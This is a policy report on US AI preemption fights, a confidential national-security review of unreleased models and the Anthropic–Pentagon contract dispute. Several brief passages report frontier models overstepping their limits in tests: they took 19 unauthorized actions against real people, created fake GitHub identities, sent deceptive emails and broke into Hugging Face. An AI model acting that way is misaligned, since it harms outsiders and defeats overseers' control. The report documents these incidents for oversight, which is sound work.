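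Fortune (2025) pointed out that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under President Biden. OpenAI may have had deeper access in mind in 2025, but the government had already been getting part of what it offered without giving anything in return.

### The letter to California

Five months later, after the Senate had refused to pause state AI laws, OpenAI wrote to California Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), dated August 11, the company asked California to treat certain frontier developers as already compliant with the state's safety requirements. A developer would qualify by signing the European Union's code of practice or by making a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency such as CAISI.

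This would have given OpenAI much of what it wanted from preemption without an act of Congress, because California would have deferred voluntarily. OpenAI would probably have qualified immediately, since it had just announced that it would sign the European code and had formally committed to testing with CAISI.

The European route was more demanding, because the European code is a published document that lists commitments, while Lehane set no minimum terms for a federal agreement. He argued that federal reviewers could run tests that "a state simply cannot do," because those tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. Under his proposal, California would have relied on these tests but might never have seen the results.

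OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day. In September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer that tests its models with CAISI still has to publish a framework. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

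### The case for OpenAI's proposal

A frontier model is the same product in every state. If California requires a safety feature, a developer will probably build it for everyone, and people in Ohio will be subject to a rule made by legislators they cannot vote out. Building a different version for each state would be worse. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier cited Hamilton and Madison when he told a House Judiciary hearing that authority over frontier models belongs with the federal government. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) also treats the question as a matter of national security and economic strength.

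Lehane's point about expertise is sound too, because testers need to know things that the federal government keeps secret to find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. OpenAI (2025) also announced the offer publicly on the day it was sent, so anyone who disliked the terms could say so, and any American developer could have joined.

Even Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research group, told a reporter that OpenAI's proposal for preemption "confuses me a little bit" (The Verge Today, 2025). The article also objects that OpenAI proposed no national framework to replace the state laws. Federal law overrides state law in many fields, but usually Congress has written some rules of its own.

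This is a serious gap, because the arguments for the proposal support something narrower than what OpenAI requested. The objection to fifty sets of rules supports having one set. Federal expertise is a good reason for federal agencies to test models for weapons risks, but a state doesn't need secret information to make a company publish a safety plan or report an accident. OpenAI's concern about the cost to start-ups is a reason to exempt start-ups but not OpenAI, whose own summary of the Newsom letter conceded that "large firms can absorb those costs."

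If Congress had adopted the proposal as written, a participating developer's main safety duties would have been the ones it volunteered for. Limiting relief from state laws to participants would have given companies some reason to stay in the program. But Lehane promised access only "where appropriate" and did not say who would decide when it was appropriate, so a company might have kept its relief while telling the government very little.

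### Two defeats in Congress

Congress's first attempt to block state AI laws did not require developers to give the government any access. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year pause on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. Senators shortened the pause to five years and then, on July 1, voted 99–1 to remove it, as Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* recounts.

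Opposition to the pause was weaker than that vote suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposes such a pause, attributes the pause's defeat to the way its sponsors had to write it. The budget bill was moving under reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but only if its provisions affect the budget. The sponsors therefore tied the pause to federal broadband money, which made it awkward to defend. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the pause, voted to remove it once a compromise collapsed, but promised to bring the idea back.

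In November President Trump urged Congress to try again to preempt state laws, either in the annual defense authorization bill or in a separate one. Lawmakers including Representative Doris Matsui (2025) wrote to the leaders of both chambers opposing preemption in the defense bill. Some Republicans outside Congress also objected, and StateScoop names Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, among them. Negotiators left preemption out of the final bill in December, and Trump said he would issue an executive order instead, according to MeriTalk. He complained that a company could not be expected to "get 50 Approvals every time they want to do something."

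### What the executive did without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, much as the failed budget provision would have done. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the response of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Butler argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and the footnote in OpenAI's own submission supports him.

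The order could still make state laws expensive to pass and defend. The White House also pressured individual legislatures, including Republican ones. In February 2026 it told leaders in Utah that it opposed a transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, which made it similar to the laws from which OpenAI had sought relief. This sort of help takes little effort from a president and needs no vote in Congress.

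Colorado is the best example of a state backing down. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a law that mainly requires giving people notice, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." xAI and the executive largely got their way. But the old act was mostly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change he already wanted.

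On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement is not binding by itself, so the preemption theory would matter only if a judge accepted it.

### Congress names its own price

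On March 20, 2026, the White House went back to Congress with a legislative framework that would override "unduly burdensome" state AI laws and leave federal oversight to existing agencies and industry standards (Freshfields, *White House Publishes AI Legislative Framework to Preempt State AI Regulation*, 2026). The framework asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body," according to Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) adds that the plan would protect developers from some lawsuits and that the technology industry praised it. An essay in Just Security criticized the wording because "undue burden" has no settled meaning in preemption law, leaving it unclear which state laws would survive.

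Winning Democrats' votes would require more than that. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that developers would have to accept audits every six months, and that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

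The draft at least addressed the objection that OpenAI's plan offered no replacement for state laws. It also changed who would learn about the models and why. OpenAI had offered to give officials access voluntarily, whereas the draft would make audits compulsory under a public law.

Within a week, the White House was offering Congress its own trade. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations in which Congress would block state AI laws and, in return, the administration would accept the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act against unauthorized digital copies of people, and federal age checks online. Free speech groups objected.

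This was an explicit exchange over preemption, but it did not include security briefings. The White House needed to offer members of Congress something they wanted, and private access to an unreleased model was of no use to legislators who would never see it. A developer can bargain with an agency by sharing secret information, but to get a law passed it also needs someone to offer Congress something in return.

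### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. As of late November, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling that settled the question.

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its aim as replacing a patchwork with uniform national standards. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply their general laws and protect children.

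Trahan has since moved away from that. On November 19 she published a plan for "floor preemption," under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. This would do almost nothing for a developer that wants relief from California's rules.

Democrats take control of the House in January, so broad preemption will be harder to pass. But a bill without preemption may fail too. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, insisted in September that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Londono (2026) also points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any AI bill. For now, state laws will most likely stay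 in force and the administration will keep fighting them one by one.

### Did access buy the executive's support?

The executive branch tried to deliver what OpenAI had asked for. Over thirteen months it pressed Congress to preempt state laws, was prepared to accept new rules for the internet in return, and acted against individual states. Some of this caused a quarrel within the president's own party.

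The Trump administration already leaned toward lighter regulation before OpenAI wrote its submission. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, and Vice President JD Vance had spoken against heavy regulation in Paris in February. Lehane quoted both men in the submission, so he knew the government's views. Judging by the timing alone, OpenAI seems to have presented its request in terms it expected officials to like.

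Other groups also wanted state AI laws preempted. Fisher Phillips' *Big Tech Calls for National AI Regulation* lists Microsoft, the trade group TechNet, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. The last two had no frontier models of their own to show the NSA, and if the White House would have listened to them anyway, OpenAI's offer of access made no difference.

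Suppose, using invented numbers, this administration was 90 percent likely to support preemption without a bargain and 99 percent likely with one. Seeing it support preemption would then raise the odds of a bargain by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who had put the chance of a bargain at 20 percent should raise it to 22 percent.

Lehane's submission proposed preemption only for participating companies. The White House's March 2026 framework also dropped that condition and would have given preemption to developers in general, including any that had never given officials access to a model. Relief that goes to every developer is a poor reward for access, because a company can get it without cooperating. It looks more like the industry-wide benefit that Stigler described than patronage for one company.

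Developers kept providing access after Congress refused to grant relief from state laws. OpenAI reaffirmed its commitment to CAISI six weeks after the Senate's 99–1 vote. In September 2026, with preemption still stalled, technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump at the White House. Continued cooperation without the main benefit is the most important kind of evidence on whether access depended on relief, but it is not conclusive. A developer might keep cooperating because it sees the executive trying to secure preemption and hopes for benefits that need no vote, such as the contracts at the end of the "glide paths." The Pentagon did award contracts to OpenAI in mid-2025, but also to Google and Anthropic, and Anthropic had not asked for relief from state laws.

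Most of the executive's conduct was normal politics, since presidents lobby for bills and sometimes sue states. A Justice Department unit that exists only to challenge state laws on one technology is more unusual. It is the best sign of special treatment, though for the industry as a whole.

OpenAI's offer fails the concealment test because OpenAI published it, but companies may have made other requests that they did not publish. A week after the deadline, according to Mintz, the government had not released the comments, so outsiders could read only those that the senders chose to publish. Lobbyists also had other ways to reach officials.

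OpenAI's published proposals show that a leading developer regarded access and legal relief as things it could trade, and was comfortable saying so publicly. They don't show that any official agreed to the trade or acted because of it. Overlap between a company's proposals and later policy is also weak evidence of influence. Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the government's recommendations reflected its own submission, although its requests were quite different from OpenAI's.

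OpenAI changed its position on state laws in August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. It asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern AI*, reports that OpenAI now favored "compatible" state laws as a possible basis for national rules. The company made its request while the White House was fighting state laws on its behalf. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors.

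## The confidential review of unreleased models

While Congress argued over state laws, President Trump created a confidential review of unreleased models through Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. The review lets a developer show the NSA and other agencies a model that few outsiders have seen, on terms the government has kept from the public, which is roughly the kind of channel a patronage bargain would need.

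### How the order works

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of a model's hacking ability. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Ropes & Gray notes that the order could have given this decision to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent.

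A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," the organizations that receive it ahead of the public. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as ending with the public release. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on September 1, the government could have it from August 2, even if the public release came in October or never happened. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

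The order left officials to work out the conditions on the government's access, which cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The condition on use could matter as much as the one on secrecy, because the NSA might want to spend those 30 days finding flaws to use in its own operations, and the order does not settle whether it may.

The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," so a developer can skip the review without violating the order. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer would need some other legal ground to object if officials kept its model for 40 days. The order does not require officials to report to Congress.

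### Hacking skill and research speed

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities." A developer whose unreleased model had doubled the pace of its AI research could complete every step of the review without anyone asking about the speedup. Many such models would probably qualify for the review, since a model that is good at AI research is likely to be good at finding software flaws. But officials would not learn from the tests how much the model had sped up the developer's research.

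The review's timing also makes it a poor way to learn about internal use. If the review had existed when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's release to partners on April 7, a 30-day examination would have started on March 8, after employees had used the model for 12 days. A model that a company never plans to release, such as Anthropic's "Model 2," has no release date to count back from. Its developer could still submit it for review voluntarily, but the order gives no particular reason to do so.

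A developer that wanted to tell the NSA about internal acceleration would therefore have to do it separately, much as it could have before June.

### The framework

Officials wrote the detailed rules in a document called the voluntary framework, due on August 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official acknowledged it was not classified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

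The next day, officials went over the framework with companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those attending. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would get the details.

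People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" could extend well beyond hacking, perhaps to internal acceleration, but a legislator who has not seen the text cannot check whether it does.

The leaks also describe limits on employees' use of their own company's model during the 30 days. The model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. This is the only reported rule that affects internal use, and a strict version could slow research at a company that relies on its newest model. But the rule seems intended to prevent theft rather than to find out what the model does for the company. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to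 release as possible, so a developer could use a model internally for months before submitting it.

The review excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan points out that this could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. It could also hurt them if customers came to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. The review also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American review would have had little effect on them anyway.

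More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that has read the rules can plan its testing and launch dates around them, and three of the largest developers also had a chance to influence the draft. The disadvantage to small companies is limited for now, because many of their models are probably not advanced enough for the review, but it would grow as their models caught up.

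The framework was still unpublished at the beginning of November. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The White House science office soon produced 132 pages but blacked out almost everything of substance, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The National Cyber Director's office nevertheless declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

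### Trusted partners

A bank that gets a powerful hacking model earlier than its competitors has a head start on finding and fixing its own security flaws. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes partner status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America." The government has not published the selection criteria or a list of partners. In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify.

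The program affected access before the framework existed. After an export order on June 12 led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide, the company could at first restore one of them, Mythos 5, only to partners that government agencies had designated. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to government-vetted partners. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief," meaning that Protect Democracy thinks it is true but has not proved it. Forlini reports separately that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9.

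Of the arrangements discussed here, the OpenAI agreement, if it exists, is the closest to a secret deal between one developer and the executive branch. But the complaint does not allege that OpenAI received anything in return.

Joint selection makes another kind of patronage possible, in which officials could reward a friendly bank or defense company with early access to a developer's model. The developer might gain a grateful customer, or might have to accept a partner it would not have chosen. Nobody has shown that officials have used the program this way, but outsiders cannot rule it out without knowing which companies were selected and by what criteria.

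### The civilian tester

CAISI was the federal government's main tester of AI models before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic let it examine their models under agreements dating from 2024. The Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in spring 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI could test models before and after release. The department had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

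Days later, CAISI's staff were told without explanation to take down the web page about the new agreements, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. The article also describes a dispute over whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should handle testing.

The order favored the security agencies. The week after Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while they put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of them, according to Gizmodo. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November CAISI was still not publishing its research.

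The halt removed a source that legislators could read without a security clearance or reliance on a developer's own account. A developer might welcome the halt, since a government report on a model's dangers is bad publicity. But OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before news of the halt. This makes the halt look less like a favor to OpenAI, although a stronger CAISI would not necessarily have published more.

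CAISI was poorly placed to resist. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director for four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since.

On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the center's name changed from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence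 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carries the AP story, describes critics' fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the arrangement.

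The two sources are anonymous, and neither described anyone changing a finding. The informality is still a problem for oversight, because an informal request might leave no document. If the president formally moved the center into the White House, legislators could read the order and ask who approved it.

Putting AI oversight in a civilian agency does not guarantee that it will be open to scrutiny, since CAISI belonged to one and still stopped publishing. Representative Lori Trahan had argued in August that oversight belongs in such an agency, "where it can be seen and questioned."

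### The request about British testers

On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, until the US government had reviewed them. Officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason for the United States to go first: "Because they're American companies."

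The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported these details, citing Politico, in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

The security argument is reasonable up to a point, because if a model can find flaws in American networks, the government has an interest in fixing them before more people get the model. But the British institute is a close ally's safety tester, and it had been telling the public things that CAISI no longer could. In August Nolan reported the institute's finding that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during tests. The models had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately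 given them internet access and turned off some safeguards.

Withholding new models from the institute would have given the American government more exclusive knowledge of them, whatever the motive. The White House dropped the request by October 11, less than three weeks after it became public, according to the Telegraph. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treats the reversal as a sign of a softer approach to international safety work, but does not establish whether publicity, British pressure or something else changed officials' minds.

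### The reasons for secrecy

The administration's case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. A published test could show attackers which abilities to look for in a model, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Protect Democracy accepts this, and its lawsuit asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified tests or threshold.

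Companies also have secrets that the review should protect. If competitors learned that a model had entered the review, they could guess that its release was about a month away. That justifies keeping individual submissions confidential, but terms that apply to every developer should not contain any one company's secrets. Whether to keep the names of trusted partners confidential is harder to decide, because thieves might target an organization that has early access to a hacking model. Anthropic nevertheless named eleven Mythos partners in April.

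Officials have also argued that they need to move fast. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science council, warned in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and he wanted to strengthen American systems before then. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs." A formal rulemaking with public comment could easily have taken longer than 60 days. Urgency is therefore a good reason for drafting the framework without one, but it does not explain why officials kept the finished document private.

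Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to improve the tests. On August 26, OpenAI and METR both published detailed accounts of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Protect Democracy argues that researchers now working on that kind of failure cannot tell whether the government tests for it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

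The benchmark should stay secret, but the case for withholding the general terms is weak. Officials may want the freedom to change the rules or apply them differently from one company to another. They could use that freedom to respond to an emergency, or just as easily to do a company a favor.

### A bargain, a regulation or a demand

The order offers developers little in return for access, and no relief from other laws. Developers can learn how the government rates their models, help choose partners and perhaps get advice from people with classified knowledge of threats. An informal seal of approval could also help sales.

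GOLD EAGLE, a program under the same order, offers something closer to legal protection. The White House launched it on July 14 as a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. Participants may be able to rely on the liability protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress has to keep renewing. A senior official acknowledged in July that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged." Congress grants this protection in public, unlike a secret promise to overlook a developer's other legal problems.

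Taking part also has drawbacks. A 30-day review could use up most of a developer's lead, since OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within about a month of its announcement. The developer might avoid that delay by doing other launch work during the review, but it would still have to trust the government with its most valuable product.

Fear of what might happen if they refuse may give developers a stronger reason to join the review than any reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the review costs a developer $100 million in delayed sales, and that an order taking its model off the market would cost $2 billion. If refusing the review raised the chance of such an order by 10 percentage points, refusal would cost an expected $200 million, so the developer should join even if no official ever threatened it. The June export order, which came ten days after Trump created the review, gave every developer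 reason to consider that risk.

That would make the review a demand in practice, although the published order doesn't make it one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Ropes & Gray expect a more gradual change, in which voluntary practices that most companies adopt become the standard everyone has to meet. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September Vance described the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Ten days later, the new task force announced what sounds much more like regulation, saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

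There is less evidence for a patronage bargain. The review is open in principle to any developer with a qualifying closed model, and no official is known to have offered a participant lighter treatment elsewhere. The June export order showed that access had given Anthropic little protection. The government has kept the review's terms secret, which is consistent with a bargain but also with wanting to keep its options open.

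Anthropic's response to the request about British testers is the best recent example of a developer giving officials something the law did not require. Anthropic could have acted out of loyalty, fear, hope of a later favor or concern about security. A refusal, and the White House's reaction to it, would have been more informative.

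## Defense contracts granted and withdrawn, 2025–2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval. A day after Anthropic announced its refusal, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the company off. The episode is the best recent evidence on whether a developer's standing with the executive branch depends on giving officials what they ask for.

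### Who holds the contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon picked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build prototype AI agents for "a variety of mission areas," according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that campaigns for civil liberties. Anthropic's two-year agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the later dispute. The Pentagon set the same ceiling for the other three developers. The government can spend up to the ceiling, but it may spend far less.

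Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Claude was the only AI tool the Pentagon allowed in classified settings until spring 2026. Toh and Ayoub add that the department had also certified xAI's Grok by March, so Grok may have had permission before anyone used it.

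By early May, seven companies had signed agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, and they are the latest known holders.

| Company | Award of July 2025 | Classified-network agreement by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, through its owner, SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection | No | Yes |

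The status of Anthropic's own agreement is unclear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company in March. But government lawyers later told Judge Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, which she attributed to an injunction she had issued.

### Money or standing

The contracts are small for companies of this size. Over two years, $200 million comes to $100 million a year. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion in early April 2026. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount, it would have supplied about 1 percent of revenue at the first rate and about 0.3 percent at the second. The money matters even less to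 Google, since $100 million is about 0.03 percent of the roughly $350 billion in revenue that its parent, Alphabet, had in 2024.

A developer might accept a small contract to be considered for larger ones. Toh and Ayoub estimate that AI-related programs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. In 2025 the Army awarded Palantir, a data analytics company, a contract worth up to $10 billion, which is 50 times the ceiling on Anthropic's agreement.

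Good standing with the government seems worth much more than the contracts. Anthropic told the court that the designation and related restrictions, if they took full effect, could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Even $2 billion would be 20 times what the July agreement could bring in in a year. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about how dealing with it might affect them. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense.

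Anthropic prepared these estimates for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to describe the harm as large. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because the figures came from after March 26, when her injunction blocked the penalties. Still, The Next Web's figures cover the whole month the penalties were in force and do not suggest that customers left in large numbers. The actual loss was probably much smaller than the threatened one.

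### The terms Anthropic refused

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both had been in its terms for military customers from the start, but Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model.

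Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that Congress had not considered when it wrote the existing laws. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

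Hegseth held that a supplier should have no veto over how the military fights. In January he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If his account is accurate, such a requirement would be a serious problem in combat. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

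The Pentagon also pointed to a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports said the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

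Both positions are reasonable. Voters can remove the officials who decide how to fight a war, but not a software company's executives. But a manufacturer may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the customer may buy from another supplier. If the Pentagon had only done that, this would have been an ordinary failed negotiation.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel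 companies to supply what is needed for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then issued an order to designate the company and forbade anyone who did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defense.

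Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force. In a message to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" and said the administration disliked Anthropic because the company favored AI regulation and had not supported Trump. If Altman was right, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it was punishing Anthropic for requesting, so the wording of the limits alone cannot explain why it treated the two companies differently.

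Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The Pentagon had issued two designations, each under a different law. Challenges under one of them, a 2018 law, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

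| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A Pentagon purchasing law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Ruling | August 27: illegal | September 25: legal, by 2–1 |

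Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had punished it without first hearing its side. Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government stopped relying on that warning and argued instead that the company might hide something in a future version.

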